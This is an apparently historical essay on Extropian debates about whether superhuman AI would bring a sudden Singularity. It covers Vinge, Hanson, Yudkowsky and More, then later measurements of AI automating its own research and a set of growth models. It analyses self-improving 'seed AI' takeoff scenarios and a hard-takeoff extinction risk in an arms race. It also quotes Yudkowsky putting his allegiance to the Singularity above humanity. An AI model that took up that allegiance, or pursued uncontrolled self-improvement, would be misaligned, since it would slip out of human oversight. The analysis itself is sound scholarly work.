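# Extropian skeptics of a sudden Singularity, 1995–2005

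## Vinge's Singularity and the Extropian discussion of 1998

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement that wanted people to use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. Between about 1995 and 2005 they argued, mostly by email, about what would happen once machines became more intelligent than people. Almost everyone in the argument expected the world to change enormously. The skeptics doubted that it would change suddenly, within days or weeks, and some also objected to the idea of a single machine controlling the world.

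Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. They later founded the Extropy Institute, in 1990 according to the Institute's closure letter, *Next Steps* (2006), or in 1992 according to Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in the debates, thought the Institute's email list probably mattered more than its conferences. He wrote that the quality of such lists varied, but that the best exchanges were well ahead of anything in print. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes one archive of the Extropians list, which holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, most of the members were young, well-educated American men with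 libertarian politics, and they tended to see the state as a threat to their plans for themselves.

### Vinge's 1993 essay

The Extropians were debating an idea from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed several ways it could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, large networks might "wake up", people might become so closely linked to their computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain.

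Vinge expected the Singularity to be fast because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because changes can only be tested by trying them in the world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that could run those experiments at much higher speeds would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. They could also design still more intelligent successors, on a still shorter time scale. The statistician I. J. Good had made the point about successors in the 1960s, calling the process an "intelligence explosion". Vinge wrote that the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye", and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the first awakening.

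Vinge called the event the Singularity because existing models of the world would stop working there, much as a smooth theory breaks down at a singularity in physics. He reported that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running at high speed, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which is qualitatively better. He doubted that speed alone would lead to the strong kind, since a thousand years of thought by a sped-up dog mind would probably not produce a human insight.

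Throughout, the debate distinguished a *hard takeoff*, in which the passage from roughly human-level AI to a transformed world takes hours, days or weeks, from a *soft takeoff*, in which it takes years, decades or longer. The definitions varied. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson quoted Vinge as giving a soft takeoff about a century. In *time will tell*, a later interview with Vinge, Marshall put a hard takeoff at about 100 hours and a soft one at years or even decades.

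### The discussion Hanson organised

Hanson, then at Berkeley, thought that people had talked a great deal about the Singularity but examined it very little. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He therefore wanted everyone to discuss a single person's version. That August, in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in at most 1,500 words each. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them in writing. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join an open debate on the list.

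Hanson invited Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, but none of them replied. The thirteen people who did were mostly science-fiction writers and regulars of the transhumanist lists. The discussion therefore lacked several of the people best placed to judge claims about the speed of AI research or economic change.

Of the commentators, Eliezer Yudkowsky described the most sudden Singularity. He divided it into two stages. In the first, the earliest transhumans appear, progress accelerates and societies come under strain, which could last a generation. The second begins when somebody writes a "seed AI", his term for a program built to rewrite and improve itself. Each improvement makes the program better at finding the next one, and because the loop runs in software, it need not wait for slower processes outside. Yudkowsky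 thought this second stage could take a fraction of a second. He also thought the seed could start far below human level, and he told those who doubted that anyone could program a human-equivalent AI that an acorn is not a tree. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date, not a prediction.

In a post from the open debate, which Hanson included in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Yudkowsky gave a looser estimate. He wrote that with a Manhattan Project behind him and as much computing power as a human brain, he could build an AI with transhuman scientific abilities within five years. The Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. The upper end of that range is nearly ten thousand times the lower end, and is too slow to count as a hard takeoff.

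Yudkowsky also welcomed the Singularity whatever it did to people. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity, because superintelligent minds would be better able than humans to work out what is good and act on it. Separately, he opposed giving an AI arbitrary goals such as "serve humans" on safety grounds, because the words could drift in meaning until "serve" meant "exterminate". He thought this precaution applied whatever goal an AI served, and that an AI whose goals rested on reasoning alone would stop working if its reasoning went wrong. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with all this but distrusted the feeling. He pointed out that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true.

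### Could anyone know what comes after?

In past conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could make a human-equivalent mind at all. Vinge found it odd that the commentators instead complained most often about his claim that nobody could know what a superhuman world would be like. He illustrated this claim by saying that humans would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand humans.

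Hanson thought the image relied on a mistaken view of understanding, in which minds sit on a single ladder of intelligence and nobody can see more than a few rungs up. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Humans crossed that line when they acquired language. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, but a human trying to understand a posthuman would not have that limitation. Hanson added that some quite stupid computer programs could already understand most things if somebody explained them in enough detail, and that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any single member to understand.

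Damien Sullivan, another commentator, reached a similar view with an argument from computing. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that a computer can. On that view, a posthuman would differ from a human as a new computer differs from an old one, in having more memory and speed. The goldfish comparison requires a difference like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan saw no evidence for such a difference above the human level.

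Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen argued only that people can predict some things about a world after superintelligence. Bostrom separated the claims that the word "singularity" covers, including that progress becomes nearly vertical, that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can predict what follows. He noted that the last claim is very strong, since it implies that knowledge of the future is impossible and not merely scarce. If so, nobody would have any reason to try to make the Singularity go well. Bostrom thought it would be better to predict the outcome from the superintelligence's values. Its creators would choose those values unless they made a serious mistake, and its technology would give it great power to reshape the world to fit them. Someone who knew which values influential people were likely to hold at the time could therefore list the likely outcomes. He also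 expected space colonisation to spread in a sphere growing at a large fraction of the speed of light, more or less whatever the values were.

Nielsen started by defining prediction as giving some outcomes more probability than others, which people could do before the 1996 American presidential election without being certain of the result. Physics and computer science already exclude some outcomes. Special relativity makes faster-than-light signals look impossible, even for a superintelligence. In 1982 physicists used only facts from the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, which suggests that present theories contain further limits that nobody has yet worked out. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could forecast social and political institutions, which are what most people would want to know about.

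Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the list, drew the opposite conclusion from the animal comparison, that people might predict posthumans at the level that matters to people without following their thoughts. Insects don't understand people, he wrote in one of the selected posts, but they do have a rough working model of the world, and humans fit into it. Butterflies flee from people as from any large animal, and lice and cockroaches thrive among humans.

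These arguments address different parts of Vinge's claim. Finney, Bostrom and Nielsen make a good case for partial prediction, but a person can predict something without understanding it, and Bostrom accepted that posthumans might be incomprehensible in an intuitive sense. Hanson disputed incomprehensibility itself, but his argument is weakest on the question of time. When Vinge restated his claim, he added that a human-level mind might understand a higher one only slowly. Sullivan had allowed for something similar, a "practical singularity" in which beings who think a thousand times faster than humans overwhelm everyone else. A world that people could understand after a century of study is unknowable in practice if it changes every week. Much of the dispute over whether people could understand a posthuman world therefore depends on how fast the transition happens.

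Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Over the previous five or ten years, he had come to find a picture like Hanson's more believable. He imagined a creature whose conscious mind was not much deeper than a human one, but which had extraordinarily good "intuition" because it drew on an enormous unconscious organisation. Yet his own intuition still favoured the strong claim. In a 2008 interview, published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he still held more firmly than most people that we cannot see beyond the Singularity, and he used the goldfish comparison again.

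### The argument over speed, and "Uncle"

After Vinge softened his wording, Hanson had few objections to it. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, posted to the list on 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote that timing was now the central issue. He said most thoughtful people would grant that, given a billion years, our descendants might build superhuman minds and a world that is very hard to picture. Vinge expected the same thing within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson and More had both challenged this, and Vinge had answered with the analogy from his 1993 essay, in which each faster way of running simulations brings faster progress.

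Hanson took the analogy to mean that faster processors bring faster progress, and he raised two objections. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years in which human brains ran no faster. Over the last century, computers had become enormously faster, with little effect on economic growth. Finney replied that computers might make little difference until they passed some threshold of power. This is a fair answer to the second objection, but it leaves open Hanson's question of how fast progress would be beyond the threshold.

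The debate then began to lose focus, as Hanson had feared. Yudkowsky offered his own account of self-improving AI as a substitute for Vinge's. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that Vinge was busy and that a coherent analysis from a supporter ought to count too. Hanson rejected the substitute because he thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent whatever Vinge had meant. Yudkowsky later summed up the two weeks in a parody of the King James Bible, in which every man sees the Singularity "as if he himself had invented it".

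Vinge's own contribution came in a message of 15 September, which Hanson forwarded the next day. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, repeated his two claims and said that they left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. For planning purposes he sorted the possibilities into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Then, with the remark that betting on this was foolish, he ranked some scenarios:

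1. a very hard takeoff, out of computing spread finely across many small connected systems;
2. no Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity;
3. tied for third, the enhancement of human intelligence by computers, and "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines grow together into something like a single organism, probably gently.

The second place is surprising because Vinge made the Singularity famous. In his written reply, he had explained the idea, half in jest, as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". The best possible performance of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same amount to that performance, and large systems would keep failing because of their complexity. He suggested that the Singularity was probably on its way if engineers began to get results from the most powerful machines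 by unpredictable, biological methods.

He also did not want the outcome he ranked first. He hoped for a soft takeoff, which he wrote would be "ever so much safer". His worst case, which he thought might be a real extinction event, was a hard takeoff in the middle of an arms race between two states. Each would be convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, and each would take bigger risks as the end came near.

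Hanson gave up about half an hour after forwarding Vinge's message. His reply, also under *Singularity: Vinge responds*, began "O.K. Uncle" (Hanson, 1998). He had assumed that Vinge had a concept and an analysis specific enough to focus a discussion. As far as he could now tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but did not count them as part of the concept and would not elaborate on or defend them.

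This is a little harsh on Vinge, who had at least offered the simulation analogy. But the analogy contains no quantities, so nobody could use it to work out whether the change would take a week or a century, or check it against the record of past progress, as Hanson wanted to do. Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff first on intuition. The post is a complaint about a missing argument and gives no reason to think a hard takeoff is unlikely.

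Some readers still thought Hanson didn't believe the Singularity would happen. When John Clark, another member of the list, wrote as though this were Hanson's view, Hanson (1998) corrected him on 27 September in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*. He had never said that, only that the Singularity's proponents had not made clear what it was or given a coherent argument for it. The strongest argument he had heard came from his own study of past jumps in the growth of the world economy, and he gave that argument "substantial credence".

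## Can an intelligence improve itself suddenly? The evidence from AI research and learning

Max More had no doubt that somebody would eventually build a human-level AI, but in his commentary for Hanson's 1998 discussion he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He noted that the usual reaction was the reverse, to doubt human-level AI but accept the jump from there to superintelligence.

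Max More accepted that engineers could speed up a human-level machine, but argued that this would not make it smarter. It would have the same limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning, and it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world, while millions working together on research would bring "impressively swift improvements", though no sudden break with the past.

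To become qualitatively smarter, the machines would need fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and More saw no reason to expect those quickly. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, yet they have not raised themselves to a higher level. An AI might think faster than any one person, but people can divide a problem among a research community. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

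The main weakness of this argument is that cognitive scientists cannot change their own brains and see whether it helps. Programmers can do that with an AI, and the AI might do it to itself. The scientists may therefore have failed partly because they lacked access, not only because they lacked ideas. Still, More was right that human-level ability is not enough by itself for a sudden jump. Anyone who expects one has to explain what the machine would do that a large community of equally clever people could not.

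### The easiest improvements come first

Hanson's objection applies even to a mind that can edit itself freely. He thought that people who expected an explosion were picturing a single engineer making itself 1% smarter, then doing the same job again slightly faster, and so on, until its intelligence reached infinity in a finite time. This only works if the job stays equally hard, but a sensible engineer starts with the easiest improvements and leaves the harder ones for later.

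Hanson gave four examples from ordinary life:

- Students learn how to learn as well as learning facts, but their productivity does not explode. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the value of further schooling eventually falls.
- Factory workers get more productive with practice, but the gains slow down over time, following a power law.
- Average IQ scores rose dramatically over the twentieth century, as the world found better ways to think and teach. They rose steadily and did not accelerate.
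- Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. The engineers' design tasks had become harder too.

The first two examples are the weakest, because a student or a factory worker learns with a brain that stays much the same. The chip engineers are the closest to a self-improving AI, since each generation of computers helps to design the next. Damien Sullivan described this loop and expected it to go on producing exponential growth, but he saw no reason for an explosion.

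A made-up example shows how much depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose an AI does all the research on itself, and each improvement makes it 10% more capable, so it does the same work 10% faster. The first improvement takes time T.

| Extra work for each further improvement | Time for each doubling of ability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Half as long as the one before | All the improvements, including the first, fit within 11T |
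| 10% | Always the same | Steady exponential growth |
| 15% | About 38% longer than the one before | Growth continues but keeps slowing |

In the first row, the improvements take T, T/1.1, T/1.1² and so on, an infinite series that adds up to 11T. Any rise in difficulty below 10% also leads to an explosion, only later. At 5%, for instance, the series adds up to 22T. A few percentage points therefore separate an explosion from a slowdown, and analogies with schools and factories are much too rough to measure so small a difference. Hanson's examples show that difficulty rises, but not that it rises faster than the ability of a mind that is improving itself.

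### EURISKO, CYC and the history of AI

On the Extropians list, Hanson asked Yudkowsky why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy, large improvements when similar processes had not. Yudkowsky answered on 8 September that the processes were not similar, because evolution had optimised humans, whereas a seed AI would optimise itself, which nothing in nature did. He said he based his forecast on having designed such a system and thought through how it would behave.

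He did make one comparison, with the history of AI research, which he saw as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He named five wins: HEARSAY II, a program that understood speech; David Marr's theory of vision; neural networks; Copycat, a program that made analogies; and EURISKO. Douglas Lenat had written EURISKO to discover useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules, so it could improve some of its own methods. In his 1998 commentary, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have given a 5% chance of a Singularity when Lenat ran EURISKO.

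Hanson replied that progress in AI seemed to depend on many small insights that take years to pick up. If half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be almost as good at programming AI as anyone else, which was plainly untrue. Lenat had drawn the same lesson from EURISKO. He concluded that researchers had already found most of the large gains, and he turned to CYC, a huge collection of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand.

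Within hours Yudkowsky had written the page, with one line for each of his five insights. For neural networks, he wrote roughly that one should capture a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He added that two sentences can state the central idea of general relativity, although understanding it takes years. This weakens Hanson's test, because an insight can be both large and slow to learn. But Yudkowsky also conceded part of Hanson's point by agreeing that the years go into learning a structure made up largely of small insights. On CYC, he wrote that "Lenat's wrong", arguing that the project had failed all its major goals and that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones.

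Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, doubted that the five were big wins. McCluskey pointed out that neural network research had begun in the 1940s, and that it was still hard to prove this research had helped advance AI. Marr had changed how researchers thought, but had no sudden effect on the vision software people used. McCluskey did not think the three programs were worth serious consideration, and argued that if advances like these produced the Singularity, the average person would take about a century to notice.

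Neural networks did turn out to be a big win, and today's leading AI systems are built on them. Yudkowsky was therefore right about their importance, and right that CYC was not the way forward. But the win took about eighty years, far more computing power, and a long series of smaller improvements. The networks also became capable by absorbing enormous amounts of text, so Lenat had a point about knowledge, even if typing it in by hand was a poor way to supply it. So far, McCluskey's description of the speed of progress fits the history better than Yudkowsky's.

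### Must feedback race ahead or stall?

Yudkowsky also argued, without relying on big wins, that an AI improving itself would go through "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". Either each gain in intelligence makes the AI efficient enough to achieve the next gain, or it doesn't. Slow progress would come only from human help or extra computing power.

Hanson found this muddled and tried to restate it as equations on 24 September. In his version, an AI has computing power, optimisation (the speed and size of its code) and intelligence, and how fast it can raise any of them depends on the present level of all three. Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, accepted the translation almost unchanged, then claimed that any reasonable equation of this kind gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp".

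This is mathematically wrong. Hanson pointed out that the result depends on the shape of the function, and that even faster-than-exponential growth can be very slow for a long time. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the standard cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), starting with an equation in which an AI's ability A grows at the rate $kA^p$. If p is one half, ability grows with the square of time, and if p is 1, it grows exponentially. It reaches infinity at a finite date only if p is greater than 1. All three cases involve feedback, but the first two curves are neither flat nor sharp.

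Yudkowsky had a better argument about time scales. Computers and brains work at such different speeds, he argued, that it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if an AI's improvement looked slow and steady to a human observer. He expected each design either to reach its full potential within hours or to need centuries. The programmers would then adjust it and run it again. Yudkowsky compared the AI to a climber on a ladder whose arms grow longer with each rung. If the climber can't reach the next rung after a few tries, it stays where it is until a human gives it a push. He thought human societies advance smoothly because they mix geniuses with ordinary researchers. An AI would be more like a world in which every physicist was a Newton until they all became Einsteins at once.

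This is a good reason to doubt that an AI working entirely alone would happen to move at a human pace. It is much weaker when people still choose the experiments, build the computers and check the results, because they set part of the pace. Yudkowsky himself allowed for this exception.

The exchange came closest to the real disagreement at the end, when Hanson imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10% better. The AI gets faster at testing and carrying out ideas, but it tries the most promising ones first, so it has to search longer for the next success. Hanson asked why its abilities should grow faster than its problems. Yudkowsky was delighted and wrote that this was the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. Hanson replied that he had already made it in his first comment on Vinge. When Yudkowsky said that the important steps were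 changes to the AI's basic architecture, Hanson answered that programmers would try the best of those first too.

In his final answer, Yudkowsky accepted that the easy gains on any one list would run out in this way. But each time the AI became more intelligent, it could write a new list, with ideas that its earlier self could not have had. If it couldn't, it had reached a bottleneck. This is his strongest reply, because students and factory workers do not get new minds when their easy gains run out. But the reply doesn't show that the new lists would be good enough, and neither man had any measurements.

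### The Moore's law argument

Hanson thought a passage in Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* came closest to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In the passage, human researchers double the speed of computers every two years until computers as capable as humans take over the research. The computers need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one year, the following two in six months, and so on. The periods add up to four years, after which computing power is infinite. Ord traces the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published a version in 1985.

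On 18 September, Hanson tested the argument against history. If the speed of progress depended on humanity's total thinking power, computers should have improved faster as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 and doubling times had not shortened to match. If it depended only on the people working on computer hardware, doubling times should have shortened in proportion to their number. Hanson believed they had not, though he asked the list whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that a crowd of computer researchers in 1700 would have achieved much, or that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

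Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback. He agreed that the scenario was not plausible, since nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He still called it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once machines affect the speed of research, we can no longer use the human record to predict that speed. This is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it also rules out using that record as evidence for a fast takeoff.

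Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the dispute in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was their word for sudden, runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky gave a new version of the argument from coincidence, saying that a self-improving AI would progress smoothly only if difficulty rose at exactly the right rate. Hanson again defended Lenat and CYC, and still thought that a capable mind needs a great many pieces of knowledge more than a brilliant design.

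### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, so researchers can test parts of this dispute. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI wrote a few per cent of the approved code at the company Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did alone, under only broad human supervision, grew from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

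Progress has also sped up. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, and Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that this beat the trend. At the earlier pace of about 14 points a year, a five-point gain would have taken a little over four months.

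One result above the trend is weak evidence of a lasting change. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, made a similar jump in April 2026 on the company's own version of the index. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates a speed-up of 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on where the new trend line starts. It also suggests that the model may have been larger than its predecessors, in which case the jump could be temporary.

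The longer acceleration is better established, but it began around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models look like one of Yudkowsky's big wins. But they raised the rate of progress, and Hanson had said in 1998 that past breakthroughs did the same rather than suddenly raising the level. Epoch AI cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The index also measures how capable the models are, not what made them so. Anthropic likewise says in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

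Evidence from inside the companies is more direct, but people disagree about how to interpret it. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its research and development "well short of" double. Individual researchers may have sped up more, because progress also depends on computing power. METR guesses that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, puts the required increase at about 5 times, and interprets Anthropic's own estimate as about 40. These estimates differ so much that nobody can tell from staff productivity how close the feedback is to sustaining itself.

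Economists have meanwhile tried to measure whether abilities grow faster than problems, as Hanson asked. They estimate the "returns to research effort", roughly how many times software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In a 2025 study that Chan and colleagues rely on, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. Applied to the made-up example, these estimates mean that each 10% improvement would need about 5% to 8% more work than the last, which is enough for an explosion. But the uncertainty is large, and for two of the three areas the plausible range extends below 1.

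Moore's law, Hanson's best example, looks less helpful to him by this measure. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies performance by about 33 million, and the number of chip engineers grew far less than that. Each doubling of their effort must therefore have produced more than one doubling of performance. Moore's law probably stayed steady because computers took over only part of the engineers' work. If they had taken over all of it, progress might well have accelerated, at least until money and factories ran short.

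In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, separates efficiency from capability, which most such estimates combine. Tadepalli objects that the usual model treats enough first-year students as equal to one outstanding researcher, which is close to More's objection that a faster mind is not a smarter one. In Tadepalli's model, AI must become both more efficient, so that the same computers do more research, and more capable, so that it can take over tasks that only humans could do before. Progress accelerates by itself only if the returns on both are above 1.

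The result would have surprised More. Tadepalli's estimate is 3.45 for capability, well above 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above it. Both are very uncertain. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations, a figure he warns is not a probability. Capability seems to be improving fast enough to sustain acceleration, and the doubt is about efficiency, meaning how much work each computer can do. But he bases his measure of capability on the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete, which doesn't show that AI will have the fundamentally new ideas about intelligence that More thought necessary.

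These calculations leave out another of More's points, that a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments. AI experiments need computing power, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether extra thinking can replace it. If it cannot, self-improvement stalls however many artificial researchers there are. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

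Even the favourable estimates imply slower progress than Yudkowsky expected. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, compared with 50% in Yudkowsky's illustration. If nothing else gets in the way, progress becomes ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation, which would be extraordinary but much slower than a transformation within days or weeks.

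Ord explains that the last step to a sudden takeoff is hard because ability cannot go to infinity by a fixed date, however large each improvement is, unless the time needed for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that, but it happens in steps, and each step must finish before the next can begin. Training a leading model can now take three months or more. An AI that improved itself within days would have to make most of its gains without a new training run of that length, for instance by adjusting an existing model or rewriting the software around it.

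## How fast can the world change? Growth models and the record of adoption

Even an AI that became superintelligent overnight could change the world only as fast as somebody built, bought and used what it designed. The skeptics could draw on economics here. In June 1998, three months before the Vinge discussion, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what a new technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person took about 35 years to double. Many enthusiasts expected economic growth to catch up with the growth in computing power.

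### What explosive growth would require

Hanson's model is about capital, by which he meant anything that helps make products people want. A factory is capital, and so is a musician's skill. People can use capital to make things to consume or to make more capital. The economy grows faster if they devote a larger share to making more capital or get a better return on it.

Hanson imagined all the investment projects that technology makes possible in a line, from the best to the worst. As people invest more, they move down the line, and the return on the last project they fund falls. Savers want a higher return before they will put off more consumption. The market return settles where the last project pays just enough to satisfy them. Hanson assumed that evolution had more or less fixed people's patience and attitude to risk, so new technology changes only the line of projects.

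Hanson thought competition would keep a few spectacular projects from speeding up growth. Nobody owns the long-term right to develop a new kind of car or colonise the moon, so companies race to be first and start as soon as they expect to earn the ordinary market return. They thereby lose the much higher return the project might have earned if everyone had waited. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems, for example, gave it very attractive investments, but companies had earlier competed harder for that position because they could foresee the rewards. A technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects may therefore leave growth unchanged. To raise growth much, it has to raise the return on the worst project that anyone funds, which means improving almost everything.

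Hanson concluded that no single technology was likely to push the economy into very fast growth quickly, because of bottlenecks. Production needs land, energy, machines, specialists, distribution and regulatory approval, and the input that improves most slowly ends up limiting the rest. If power stations could generate electricity for almost nothing, consumers would still pay for its transport, which he said made up most of the price. Computers were getting cheaper very fast, but training people to understand both computers and the businesses using them was not.

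Hanson acknowledged that the argument about races works only if competitors see the opportunity coming. It doesn't apply to a project that nobody else expects or can copy, which is roughly how Yudkowsky pictured a seed AI. The argument about bottlenecks still applies, because even a secret project needs electricity and machines.

In an appendix, Hanson put the model into equations. For 1995 they work out as follows:

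- People discount the future by 3% a year (p), and consumption per person grows by 2% (g). With a typical aversion to risk (a = 1), savers want a return of p + ag, which is 5%.
- Investors keep half of what their projects return (i = 0.5), a figure Hanson chose "somewhat arbitrarily", and the rest goes to others, such as people who copy their ideas. A project that pays its investors 5% must therefore return 10% in total.
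- Population grows by 1.4% (n), so total consumption grows by 3.4%. With a return of 10%, this means that people use 34% of capital to make more capital (s).

Together, the equations give total growth as

$$g + n = \frac{s(p - an)}{i - as}$$

The bottom of the fraction approaches zero as savings approach 50%, and growth shoots up. With everything else at its 1995 value, the formula gives these results:

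| Savings | Total return on the worst project | Market return | Total growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 5% | 3.4% | 20 years |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 14% | 5 years |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 78% | 11 months |

Hanson printed nearly the same expression, but as a formula for g alone. This seems to be a slip, since the formula gives 3.4% for 1995 but his own table lists g as 2%.

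People would save 45% only if technology offered so many good projects that even the worst returned 32% a year, more than three times the 1995 figure. The table therefore doesn't mean that people could cause an explosion by saving more. An explosion also requires that investment benefit outsiders on balance and that population growth stay below about twice its 1995 rate.

Hanson thought all new technologies together might eventually do what no single one could. He calculated savings as a share of their upper limit, and found that the share rose from 13% in 1750 to 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If the trend continued, it would come close to 100% around 2150, which he called "possible, though not obvious". The evidence for this date is weak, because the 1750 figure comes from two countries, the 1825 figure comes from seven, and Hanson inferred savings from growth rates instead of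 measuring them directly. In his model the share can approach 100% only if growth becomes enormous, so extending the trend that far already assumes explosive growth.

### Hunting, farming, industry and a possible fourth mode

Hanson soon had a much more dramatic forecast. On 11 September 1998, in the middle of the Vinge debate, he finished the first version of the study of past growth to which he gave "substantial credence" later that month. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world output over two million years, most of them by the economic historian Brad De Long, and fitted them with a series of growth modes. These are long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. His revision of May 2000 gave these figures:

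| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as hunting economies, and industrial economies about 145 times as fast as farming ones. After another jump of similar size, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) told the Extropians list that he was now more or less predicting a "singularity" within a century. Three weeks later he called this "a fantastic and radical prediction". He was asking about one more jump, and thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series. Finney had interpreted the paper more boldly in October 1999, as pointing to doubling times of a year or two, then weeks, and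 soon after that "a singularity again".

The forecast of one or two weeks is much less certain than it sounds, because it depends on which curve Hanson fitted. His preferred model allows a new mode either to replace the old one or to grow alongside it. He also tried adding exponential curves together, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for the preferred model. The sum of exponentials gives a next doubling time of about two and a half weeks to four years. *The Economics of Science Fiction*, a page on which Hanson listed his papers, gives a range of one month to four years for the original 1998 version.

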